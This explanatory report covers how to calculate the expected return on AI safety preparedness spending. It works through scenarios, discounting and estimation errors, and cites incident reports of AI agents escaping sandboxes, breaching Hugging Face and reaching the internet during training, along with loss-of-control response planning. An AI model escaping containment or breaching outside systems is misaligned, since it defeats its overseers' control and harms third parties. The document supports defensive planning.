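# Estimating the expected return on AI safety preparedness when the payoff lies in unlikely scenarios

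## What does a return on preparedness mean?

AI safety preparedness is spending now to make a serious AI incident less likely or less damaging. An organisation's preparedness programme covers testing, security, monitoring, response plans and drills. The incidents range from a customer-service system that leaks personal data to a model that its developer can no longer control. Most of them will probably not happen in any given year, so comparing last year's spending with last year's savings would show very little. Analysts instead calculate an expected return by setting out the possible futures, giving each one a probability, and comparing how much the programme would reduce losses on average with what it costs.

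### What a programme contains

A company that deploys AI from an outside supplier can start with small precautions. For example, a bank might let an AI agent answer customers and issue refunds. Before launch, staff try to trick the agent into paying people who aren't owed a refund. After launch, they cap the refunds it can issue without human approval, log its actions and watch for odd patterns. They also agree in advance who can switch the agent off and how the call centre would take over its work, and they rehearse the handover.

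A frontier laboratory, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, has to guard against the model as well as its users. OpenAI is a useful example because it rebuilt much of its programme after an accident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach), and has its strongest models look for ways to escape. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Some safeguards depend on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability,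 which requires stronger protections. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR and Apollo Research among the outside groups that evaluate the company's models and monitoring.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams run preparedness exercises. According to Curi, the executives' planning is mainly about educating members of Congress. That might limit the damage to the companies but would do less for the people an incident hurts, which is one reason a company's return on preparedness can differ from society's.

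For a government, preparedness largely means learning of an emergency in time and knowing who will act. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes hotlines with trained AI specialists, resident inspectors inside AI companies like those used in nuclear safety, response plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also proposes proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and joint tabletop exercises for officials and companies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). As an example of a government drill, the research institute RAND runs exercises in which participants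 play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), by another RAND team, identifies gaps in such arrangements. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Detection currently relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, though a model may behave differently under test. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment may fail if the system gains significant resources before anyone notices. The paper recommends that developers write escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.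 The missing threshold matters for any estimate of return because an organisation can pay for excellent monitoring and still lose a day debating whether an alert is an emergency.

### Prevention and mitigation

Some of this spending goes to prevention, which makes incidents rarer, and some to mitigation, which limits the damage when they happen. The bank's attempts to trick its own agent before launch are prevention. The cap on refunds is mitigation, because a bad refund can still go out but will be small. OpenAI's network isolation is meant to prevent escapes, whereas its "control room" matters only after something has gone wrong. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes the control room as able to halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

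Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends on what counts as the incident. An alarm that sounds half an hour after an agent leaves its sandbox is mitigation if the incident is the escape, but prevention if the incident is a break-in at another company the next day. An analyst has to choose one definition and keep to it, or she may count the same benefit twice.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. He separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Containing the AI and neutralising the threat make sense when control can be regained. When it can't, he thinks the only spending that helps is what has already gone into resilience, which leaves the AI less to attack. In years without an incident,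 this kind of mitigation is no cheaper than prevention.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending, uses "prevention costs" for the costs of any measure to prevent, reduce, transfer or avoid a risk. The term could mislead, because it includes what this report calls mitigation. *The Green Book* calls the damage itself "impact costs" and the repair work "correction costs". In these terms, a preparedness programme is a prevention cost that an organisation pays to lower its impact and correction costs.

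### Expected value and the measures built on it

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance this year of an AI incident that would cost it $50 million, and a 98 per cent chance of no incident. Its expected loss is

0.02 × $50 million + 0.98 × $0 = $1 million.

The company will lose either nothing or $50 million. The $1 million is what a large number of identical companies with independent risks would lose on average.

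If a programme that costs $400,000 halves the chance of the incident to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $500,000, so the expected avoided loss is also $500,000. A programme that left the chance at 2 per cent but halved the damage to $25 million would avoid the same expected loss. Doing both would leave an expected loss of 0.01 × $25 million = $250,000. Together they would avoid $750,000 rather than the full $1 million, because reducing the damage avoids less expected loss when incidents are rarer.

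Two measures compare the avoided loss with the cost:

Expected return = (expected avoided loss − programme cost) ÷ programme cost

Benefit-cost ratio = expected avoided loss ÷ programme cost

For the $400,000 programme that halves the chance, the expected return is 25 per cent and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.25. The ratio always equals the return plus one. (With more than two outcomes, the avoided loss becomes a sum over all of them.)

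Net present value is an amount of money: benefits minus costs, after scaling down later amounts to what they are worth today. With an annual discount rate *r*,

Net present value = sum over years *t* of (benefit in year *t* − cost in year *t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*.

HM Treasury sets the discount rate, *r*, at 3.5 per cent for the first thirty years, so £1,000 five years from now counts as £842. Discounting lowers the return on preparedness because the cost tends to come before the benefit. If the company pays $400,000 today to avoid a $500,000 loss in five years, the benefit is worth about $421,000 now, and the return drops from 25 per cent to about 5 per cent. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes a full calculation for an invented project whose benefits have a present value of £3,540,000 against costs of £2,959,000. The net present value is £581,000 and the benefit-cost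 ratio is 1.196, a return of 19.6 per cent.

The measures can disagree about which programme is better. Consider a larger company with an expected loss of $8 million a year from AI incidents, and two programmes it could adopt, with all amounts falling in the same year so that discounting plays no part:

| Programme | Cost | Expected avoided loss | Benefit-cost ratio | Expected return | Net value |
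|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response plan and a yearly drill | $0.1m | $0.5m | 5 | 400% | $0.4m |
| The same, plus testing and constant monitoring | $2m | $4m | 2 | 100% | $2m |

The small programme has four times the return of the large one, and a high ratio is easier to reach when the cost is low. But the company is $1.6 million better off in expectation with the large programme, because the extra $1.9 million of spending reduces expected loss by a further $3.5 million. The small programme's higher return would favour it only if the company could buy the plan and drill twenty times over with similar benefit each time, and a second response plan for the same incident adds almost nothing.

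Official guidance mostly favors net value. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023) generally preferred the project with the highest discounted net benefits. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked that edition and restored the 1992 one, which also uses net present value as its standard criterion. In *Advice on Guidance* (2025), a peer review of draft US rules for regulatory analysis, one reviewer specifically praised the draft's warning that benefit-cost ratios are not meaningful indicators of net benefits.

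Another weakness of ratios, as HM Treasury points out, is that they depend on bookkeeping. Suppose a programme costs $4 million, avoids $8 million of losses and saves $1 million of staff time. Counting the saving as a benefit gives a ratio of 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, while counting it as a lower cost gives 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67. The net value is $5 million either way. Ratios are useful when a fixed budget has to cover many separate projects, because they show what each dollar achieves. Even so, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) denies that the ministry allocates funds simply by ranking projects with different objectives by their ratios.

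### How preparedness differs from a factory

An organization that spends money on AI safety preparedness can check what it cost, but not what it returned. A company that builds a factory can check both, because within a few years the revenue in its accounts shows roughly how far off its forecast was.

The cost of preparedness comes whether or not anything goes wrong, and it is larger than the safety team's salaries. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledges that its safety requirements slow model releases, and delay costs a company revenue.

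The benefit of preparedness is a loss that does not occur. Measuring it would require comparing the world with the programme to the same world without it, and only one of these exists. A long period without incidents provides little evidence of whether the programme works. For the company discussed earlier, with a 2 per cent annual risk, the chance of ten years without an incident is about 90 per cent if the programme halves the risk and about 82 per cent if it does nothing. A director who starts at even odds on whether the programme works should therefore move to only about 53 per cent after a decade without an incident. Distinguishing the two rates statistically would take roughly 2,300 company-years of records with the programme and as many without it (at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power). An incident would not settle the question either, because a programme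 that halves the risk still leaves nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one in the decade.

The company would also have some safeguards without the programme. If the bank's software supplier already watches for suspicious refunds, the benefit of the bank's own monitoring includes only the ones the supplier would miss. The Office of Management and Budget similarly required federal agencies to count only incremental benefits, excluding any that would have happened anyway.

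Occasionally a company can make part of the missing comparison. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. This is decent evidence that staff would have had time to act, but weaker evidence about how much harm they would have prevented. The alert alone would not have stopped the agents, and because OpenAI strengthened the system after this incident, it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

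A live case in September 2026 avoids the hindsight problem. A model in training exploited a fault in the network's address system to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody knows what the model would have done if it had had another day. According to IT之家, OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, so part of the cost of preparedness depends on whether incidents occur.

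### Why decision-makers want a figure anyway

A board might reasonably ask whether to put a number on the return at all. HM Treasury concedes that estimating probabilities is often difficult and subjective, and that a robust expected value may not be practical for every proposal. A figure such as "25 per cent" can also seem far more reliable than the guesses behind it.

Safety work competes with other uses of the same resources. The computing power that runs monitors could train or serve models, and the $2 million for testing could go to a sales team with a revenue forecast. If a safety team can only say that incidents would be bad, the board has no basis for choosing between a $100,000 programme and a $2 million one.

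Deciding whether to fund preparedness implies a judgement about the odds, even if nobody estimates them. The $400,000 programme that halves the chance of a $50 million loss pays for itself if the chance of the incident is above 1.6 per cent, since 0.016 × 0.5 × $50 million = $400,000. A board that turns it down as poor value is acting as though the chance were lower.

This argument is limited because the board may have other reasons to refuse. It may have a better use for the money, or doubt that the programme would halve the expected loss. If the directors think the programme would remove only a tenth of that loss, the chance of an incident would have to exceed 8 per cent before the spending paid off. If the board refuses without giving reasons, nobody can tell whether it doubts the danger or the programme's effectiveness, and addressing each doubt requires different evidence.

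## How is the expected return calculated?

A company faces AI incidents of very different sizes, so one probability and one loss are rarely enough. An analyst therefore adds up the expected avoided loss over several possible futures, called scenarios:

Expected avoided loss = sum over scenarios of *p* × *L* × *e*

A scenario's weight, *p*, is its probability, and *L* is the loss it would cause without the programme. The programme's effectiveness, *e*, is the fraction of the scenario's expected loss that the programme removes.

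A hypothetical company worth $12 billion sells AI agents to other businesses. Its board is deciding whether to fund a preparedness programme that would cost $20 million over five years. All amounts are present values.

### Setting up the scenarios

The analyst first sets the period at five years, to match the programme's funding. She chooses to count only losses the company itself would bear, such as compensation, fines, repairs and lost profit, so the result is a private return. A social return would also include the harm to customers and everyone else.

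She then divides the possible futures into scenarios that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Sorting them by cause would be awkward, because a stolen model, a data leak and a lawsuit can all be parts of one incident. It is easier to sort them by the worst incident of the five years:

- **No serious incident.** The company has only the small faults that any software business deals with.
- **Contained incident.** The worst incident costs less than $200 million. For example, an agent leaks customer records and staff shut it off within days.
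- **Major incident.** The worst incident costs between $200 million and $3 billion. For example, agents damage several clients' systems and the company withdraws its main product for months.
- **Company-threatening incident.** The worst incident costs more than $3 billion, perhaps because regulators stop the company from selling AI at all.

If a contained incident and a major one both happen within the five years, that future belongs to the major scenario, and its loss includes the losses from both. The analyst sorts each future by what would happen without the programme, so a major incident still counts as major even if the programme reduces its loss to $150 million.

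The weights also describe the world without the programme, but with the safeguards that the company already has or would adopt anyway. She gives the four scenarios weights of 80, 15, 4.5 and 0.5 per cent. Forecasts, incident records and expert judgement can all inform such weights. Each loss is an average over the futures in its scenario: $40 million for a contained incident, $600 million for a major one and $10 billion for one that threatens the company.

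### Effectiveness

Effectiveness combines prevention and mitigation. Let *r* be the fraction by which the programme cuts the probability of an incident, and *m* the fraction by which it cuts the severity of the incidents that still happen. The scenario's expected loss falls from *p* × *L* to *p*(1 − *r*) × *L*(1 − *m*), so the fraction removed is

*e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*).

For the major incident, the analyst estimates that testing and security would cut the probability by 25 per cent, and that monitoring and a rehearsed response would cut the loss by 20 per cent. The probability falls from 4.5 to 3.375 per cent and the loss from $600 million to $480 million. The expected loss falls from $27 million to $16.2 million, a reduction of 40 per cent. Adding the two cuts would give 45 per cent and overstate the benefit by $1.35 million.

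She puts effectiveness at 50 per cent for a contained incident but only 20 per cent for one that threatens the company, since an incident that large would probably have got past several safeguards already.

The formula may overstate the benefit because it assumes that a prevented incident leaves no loss. Prevention might instead turn some major incidents into contained ones. In this example, the programme prevents major incidents in 1.125 per cent of futures (a quarter of 4.5 per cent). If each of those futures still cost the company $40 million, the expected benefit would be $450,000 smaller. This correction is minor here, but it would matter more if the losses from major and contained incidents were closer in size.

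### The result

| Scenario | Weight (*p*) | Loss without programme (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Effectiveness (*e*) | Expected avoided loss (*p* × *L* × *e*) | Average gain or loss from the programme if the scenario occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 80% | $0 | $0 | n/a | $0 | −$20m |
| Contained incident | 15% | $40m | $6m | 50% | $3.0m | $0 |
| Major incident | 4.5% | $600m | $27m | 40% | $10.8m | +$220m |
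| Company-threatening incident | 0.5% | $10bn | $50m | 20% | $10.0m | +$1,980m |
| Total | 100% | | $83m | | $23.8m | +$3.8m (weighted average) |

Without the programme, the company's expected loss over five years is $83 million. The programme would avoid $23.8 million of that at a cost of $20 million:

Expected return = ($23.8 million − $20 million) ÷ $20 million = 19 per cent.

The benefit-cost ratio is 1.19 and the net value is $3.8 million.

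However, the company will probably not see a gain. In the 80 per cent of futures without a serious incident, it spends $20 million and avoids no losses. In the contained scenario, the programme avoids $20 million in losses on average, which only covers its cost. So, taking each scenario at its average, the programme at best breaks even in 95 per cent of futures. The company-threatening scenario has a weight of 0.5 per cent but accounts for 42 per cent of the expected benefit. Without it, the expected avoided loss would be $13.8 million, less than the programme costs.

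### Origins in computer security

Computer security specialists have used this kind of calculation for more than fifty years. The US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) showed federal agencies how to estimate an "annual loss expectancy" for their computer centres. In one example, a minor fire had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $97,000, a major fire in the building had a 5 per cent chance and would cost $137,000, and a fire that destroyed everything had a 0.05 per cent chance and would cost $6.685 million. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of about $19,900 a year. Under the guidelines, protective measures should cost less per year than the expected annual loss they prevent.

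The total-loss fire accounts for 17 per cent of the expected loss from fire. For the $12 billion company, the rarest scenario accounts for 60 per cent of the expected loss, so the result depends much more on a probability that nobody can observe directly.

Annual loss probabilities can also add up to more than 1, which matters when an analyst borrows them as scenario weights. In the 1974 example of power failures, the annual probabilities of delays of one hour, four hours, eight hours and a day were 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09. These add up to 1.25, which is possible because a computer centre can suffer several delays in one year. Scenario weights have to add up to 1, because only one of the futures will happen.

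The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) made the method simpler and better known. Adapting a procedure by Robert Courtney of IBM, it defined annual loss exposure as the dollar impact of an event multiplied by how often it happens per year. Agencies could round impacts to the nearest power of ten and frequencies to a similarly coarse scale. For example, a $1 million loss once in 30 years came to about $30,000 a year. The guideline treated estimates within a factor of ten as accurate enough in most cases, because agencies could refine the important ones when choosing safeguards. Such rough estimates are sensible for finding the biggest threats, but far too coarse to show whether a programme with a 19 per cent return would pay for itself.

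In *How Much Is Enough?*, Soo Hoo writes annual loss expectancy as a sum over harmful outcomes, which is the *p* × *L* part of the formula. He objects that a single total cannot distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophic ones. The scenario that could ruin the $12 billion company adds $50 million to its expected loss, the same amount as a certain $50 million loss that the company would survive. This is a good reason to show the board the whole table and not just the total.

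The phrase "return on security investment" came into use later. *Return On Security Investment (ROSI) A Practical Quantitative Model* (Sonnenreich, Albanese and Stout, 2005) cites a special issue of *Secure Business Quarterly* on the subject from late 2001. According to the trade magazine siliconindia, one early user, a team at Idaho, defined it as the savings from a security tool minus the tool's cost, which is closer to a net value than a percentage.

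By the time of ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, it was a ratio:

Return on security investment = (annual loss expectancy × mitigation ratio − cost) ÷ cost

The mitigation ratio is the fraction of the expected loss that a measure removes, so it corresponds to *e*. In ENISA's example, a company suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, for an annual loss expectancy of €75,000. Anti-virus software that costs €25,000 a year would block 80 per cent of the attacks and avoid €60,000 in losses, a return of 140 per cent. The expected return on AI preparedness is calculated the same way, but over several scenarios, with a separate effectiveness for each.

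Analysts of counter-terrorism spending use the same inputs, which Stewart and Mueller (2012) list as threat probabilities, risk reductions, losses and the costs of the security measures.

### Comparing benefits with costs

A programme can have a positive return overall even if some parts cost more than they save. In 1979 the National Bureau of Standards told agencies to compare costs and benefits for each measure alone, for the whole package, and for what each measure adds to the others. Suppose that $5 million of the $12 billion company's programme pays for a second monitoring system that adds only $2 million to the expected avoided loss. Dropping that system would leave a $15 million programme with an expected avoided loss of $21.8 million. The return would rise from 19 to 45 per cent, and the net value from $3.8 million to $6.8 million.

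Some companies use a spending cap. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb argued in 2002 that the best amount to spend on information security never exceeds 37 per cent of the expected loss. For the $12 billion company, the cap would be about $31 million, so the $20 million programme falls within it. But a $20 million programme that achieved nothing would too, because the cap doesn't depend on how effective the programme is. ENISA also cites a later study which found that there may be no fixed percentage. The cap could be a useful warning against overspending, but it can't replace calculating how much loss a particular programme would avoid.

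### Discounting

The choice of discount rate can change the return considerably. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026), a guide for cybersecurity managers, gives the example of a bank that buys email filtering to guard against ransomware. The bank pays $700,000 up front and $100,000 in each of the next three years, and its expected loss falls from $850,000 to about $283,000 a year. Without discounting, it spends $1 million to avoid $1.7 million in losses, a return of 70 per cent. At a discount rate of 15 per cent, the avoided losses are worth $1.29 million and the costs $928,000. The net present value is then about $366,000, a return of 39 per cent.

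Discounting can also turn a gain into a loss. In another of their examples, a consulting firm pays the same price for the filtering but would avoid only $400,000 a year. The investment's return is 20 per cent before discounting, but its net present value is about −$15,000.

A discount rate of 15 per cent is much higher than the 3.5 per cent that HM Treasury sets for public projects. Stogner and Voicu recommend starting from the company's cost of capital, because the company could have put the money into another investment that earned that return. The cost of capital is the return that the company's lenders and shareholders require.

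The analyst has to discount both the programme's costs and the losses it avoids. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the $12 billion company's programme, with a present value of $20 million, might consist of five payments of $4.8 million, one at the start of each year. A major incident with a present value of $600 million would cost about $761 million if it happened halfway through the five years. If all the incidents came at the halfway point and the analyst discounted the costs but not the losses, the expected avoided loss would appear to be $30.2 million and the return 51 per cent.

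Some companies add a risk premium to the discount rate when a project's benefits are uncertain. Stogner and Voicu warn that this can lead to "double-discounting", which penalises a project twice for the same uncertainty, if the analysis already represents that uncertainty with probabilities. The $12 billion company's weights already include an 80 per cent chance that the programme avoids no losses. If the analyst also raised the discount rate on the avoided losses from 10 to 15 per cent because they might never occur, the return would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent.

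### Common errors

**Overlapping scenarios.** Suppose a colleague worried about agents stealing data adds this to the table as a fifth scenario, with a weight of 2 per cent, a loss of $300 million and an effectiveness of 40 per cent. This adds $2.4 million to the benefit and raises the return to 31 per cent, but it counts the same loss twice because the major scenario already includes a theft of that size. The weights now sum to 102 per cent, which should reveal the mistake unless someone cuts "no serious incident" to 78 per cent to bring the total back to 100.

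Separate risk estimates can overlap in less obvious ways when the risks share a cause. For example, two departments might each estimate the loss from a failure at the same AI supplier, and both might include the cost of replacing the supplier. Stogner and Voicu advise analysts to record such connections before adding the estimates together.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, criticise US officials for focusing on worst cases and for adding probabilities that they should multiply. The $12 billion company could make both mistakes. Entering the worst possible loss of $12 billion in the last scenario, instead of the average of $10 billion, would raise the return to 29 per cent.

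Adding the probabilities of steps that must all happen overstates the risk. Suppose a company-threatening incident requires an AI agent to escape its controls (a 10 per cent chance), then to go unnoticed for a week (20 per cent if it escapes), and then to cause enormous damage (25 per cent if it goes unnoticed). The chance of all three is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.5 per cent. Adding the three probabilities would give 55 per cent.

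An analyst who left out effectiveness would count the whole expected loss as avoided. She would compare the $20 million cost with the full $83 million and report a return of 315 per cent. This mistake is easy to make, and Stogner and Voicu make it in their own guide. For the bank's first year, they subtract the $700,000 cost of the email filter from the full $850,000 expected loss and report a return of 21 per cent. Their table shows that the filter avoids only $567,000 a year, so the first-year return is −19 per cent.

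A legal test for negligence has a similar weakness if taken literally. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone who causes an injury is negligent if adequate precautions would have cost less than the probability of the injury times its severity. That comparison works for precautions that remove the whole risk, but most remove only some of it. Soo Hoo quotes a more careful version, which compares the cost of each small increase in safety with its benefit.

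Mixing annual and five-year figures would give the wrong return. The weights in the table and the $20 million cost both cover five years. If the analyst used annual probabilities but kept the five-year cost, the expected avoided loss would be about $4.8 million and the return −76 per cent. If she mistook the five-year weights for annual ones and multiplied the benefit by five, the expected avoided loss would be $119 million and the return 495 per cent.

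If the chance of an incident is *q* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵. Multiplying the annual chance by five gives a close approximation only when *q* is small. For an annual chance of 2 per cent, it gives 10 per cent instead of the correct 9.6 per cent, but for 20 per cent it gives 100 per cent instead of 67 per cent.

**Leaving out delay and staff time overstates the return.** The price of the tools is the easiest cost to find, but it may be a small part of the total. In ENISA's anti-virus example, licences account for only €15,000 of the €25,000 annual cost. The rest covers training, installation, maintenance and similar work. A manager who counted only the licences would report a return of 300 per cent instead of 140 per cent. Stogner and Voicu's list of costs also includes slower systems, the handling of false alarms and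 the eventual removal of the tool.

For an AI company, the largest cost left out of the estimate might be the profit it loses when safety reviews delay a product. If the $12 billion company's $20 million estimate left out $2 million of lost profit and $2 million of engineers' time, the cost would be $24 million and the return about −1 per cent. The calculation should exclude money the company has already spent. The National Bureau of Standards advised agencies to count only the annual maintenance of safeguards they had already installed, since no decision could recover the installation cost.

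A programme also takes time to start working. If it took a year to build, the effectiveness figures in the table described only the finished programme, and the risk was the same every year, the company would get only four-fifths of the benefit. The expected avoided loss would be $19 million and the return about −5 per cent. Each *e* should therefore be an average over the whole period, including the time staff spend installing tools or learning the response plan.

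Two safeguards may each look worthwhile because they would stop the same incident, so adding their returns together counts that benefit twice. The National Bureau of Standards' 1974 guidelines compare two measures that would save $24,000 and $25,000 a year after their own costs. Together they would save $29,000 a year, not $49,000, because both figures include the same $20,000 of avoided loss from one threat. Adding the first measure to the second is therefore worth only $4,000 a year.

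Insurance can cause the same problem. If an insurer would pay $100 million of a major loss, the company bears only the remaining $500 million. The analyst may count any reduction in premiums from the programme, but she can't also count the insured $100 million as a loss the company avoids.

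## Where do the scenario probabilities come from?

The analyst at the $12 billion company gave her four scenarios probabilities of 80, 15, 4.5 and 0.5 per cent. She could base such probabilities on incident records, models that break an incident into steps, rates from insurers and other industries, and expert judgement. Incident records are most useful for the smaller incidents. She would have to rely mostly on judgement for the company-threatening scenario, which accounts for 42 per cent of the programme's benefit. Expert estimates of extreme AI risks can differ by more than a factor of 100.

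### From a yearly rate to a scenario weight

Incident records and risk models usually give a rate, such as 0.04 incidents a year, but a scenario weight is a probability for the whole period. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate,

Chance of at least one incident = 1 − exp(−rate × years).

The formula comes from dividing the period into *n* short intervals. The chance of no incident in any of them is about (1 − rate × years ÷ *n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−rate × years) as *n* grows. A rate of 0.04 a year gives a five-year probability of 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18.1 per cent. The probability never exceeds 100 per cent, even at high rates. For example, a rate of two a year gives 99.995 per cent over five years.

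The analyst sorts the company's futures by their worst incident, so the probability of each scenario must exclude futures that also have a worse incident. Suppose company-threatening incidents happen at a rate of 0.001 a year, major ones at 0.0093 and contained ones at 0.0344. Over five years, the probability of the company-threatening scenario is 1 − exp(−0.005), or 0.5 per cent. The probability of the major scenario is the chance of at least one major incident and no company-threatening one, which is 4.5 per cent. The probability of the contained scenario, calculated the same way, is 15 per cent. Converting the contained rate directly would give 15.8 per cent, because it would include futures that also have a major or company-threatening incident.

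A constant rate is a strong assumption for a technology that changes this quickly. If the rate started at 0.01 and doubled every year, the five yearly rates would add up to 0.31 and the chance of an incident would be 27 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at a constant 0.01.

### Counts of past incidents

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached computer systems outside the companies that ran them. One case was the attack on Hugging Face. If an analyst counts one case for each company and treats eight laboratories as comparable over one year, the rate is four cases in eight laboratory-years, or 0.5 a year. That implies a 92 per cent chance that a given laboratory has at least one case in five years. With so few cases, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.14 to 1.3 a year, so the five-year chance could be anywhere from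 49 per cent to near certainty.

The count also depends on what the analyst calls a case. If she includes the OpenAI model that reached the internet during training in September, the total rises to five and the rate to 0.63. Some cases might cost a company so little that they belong in the "no serious incident" scenario. A frontier laboratory that tests its models' hacking skills also runs different risks from a company that only sells agents. If the $12 billion company ran similar tests, a 15 per cent weight for a contained incident would look low to me by comparison with the laboratories. Otherwise, the 2026 cases are only weak evidence against that weight.

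Unreported incidents are another problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts, who worried that developers publicise good results and leave out failures. Records often omit what the AI contributed, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. Scams, fraud and fake intimate images are well-known harms, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

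None of this determines the weight of the company-threatening scenario. The analyst gives that scenario 0.5 per cent and all incidents that are at least major 5 per cent, which implies that one in ten of those incidents would threaten the company. If it were one in fifty, the expected return would fall from 19 to −16 per cent. An analyst can't tell which ratio is right from a record of smaller incidents, and the worst incidents may also have different causes from the common ones.

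A clean record still leaves much uncertainty about a scenario's probability. Suppose 100 comparable companies had each operated for five years without a company-threatening incident. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no incidents would still be 5 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with any five-year weight from zero to about 3 per cent, and any return from −31 to about +265 per cent.

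### Models that break an incident into steps

A risk model replaces one hard question with several easier ones. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm. They developed their six-step method on cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI.

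The first step is to choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The example lists allow 560 combinations, which are narrowed by asking which have happened before, which are plausible and where AI would help most. The second step is to break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attack must complete, and the damage.

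Third, they estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on historical rates and case studies. For example, suppose five groups each try twice a year to disable the $12 billion company's clients through its agents. A group can get in by deceiving an employee (a 10 per cent chance) or by exploiting a software flaw (also 10 per cent), so its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent. It must then plant malicious code unnoticed (10 per cent) and keep the clients' systems down long enough to cause a major loss (5 per cent). All three steps must succeed, so each attempt has a 0.19 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.095 per cent chance of success. Ten attempts a year give an expected 0.0095 successes a year, or a 4.6 per cent chance of at least one over five years.

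The fourth step is to choose evidence about what AI can do, usually scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In the fifth step, experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them, giving a best guess and a plausible range each time. If they conclude that AI would double the number of attempts and raise the chance of deceiving an employee to 20 per cent, the five-year probability would rise from 4.6 to 13 per cent. The analyst's 4.5 per cent weight for all major incidents would then be too low, unless she had reason to doubt one of the links.

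Finally, a computer simulation repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time combining values drawn from the experts' ranges, to produce a distribution of possible risks.

Estimating the effect of AI in a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to simulate five cybersecurity experts. When they gave these simulated experts two benchmarks of similar skills, the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the estimates are consistent, but weak evidence that they are accurate. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used human and simulated experts to build nine risk models, and found that AI made attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets.

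Treating the steps in a scenario as independent can understate the probability of a rare outcome. Jackson and colleagues point out that most models do this, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. In the previous section, the chances that an agent would escape, go unnoticed and cause enormous damage (10, 20 and 25 per cent) multiplied to 0.5 per cent. Suppose instead that the agent is equally likely to be very capable, which multiplies each of these probabilities by 1.5, or less capable, which halves them. Each probability has the same average as before, but the chance of all three events rises to 0.875 per cent, and the return rises from 19 to 56.5 per cent.

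Modelling how quantities depend on each other gets difficult quickly, because five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related and ten form 45. Extra detail can also make a result look more accurate than its inputs justify. Most models describe one attack against fixed defences, but real attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because a model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong.

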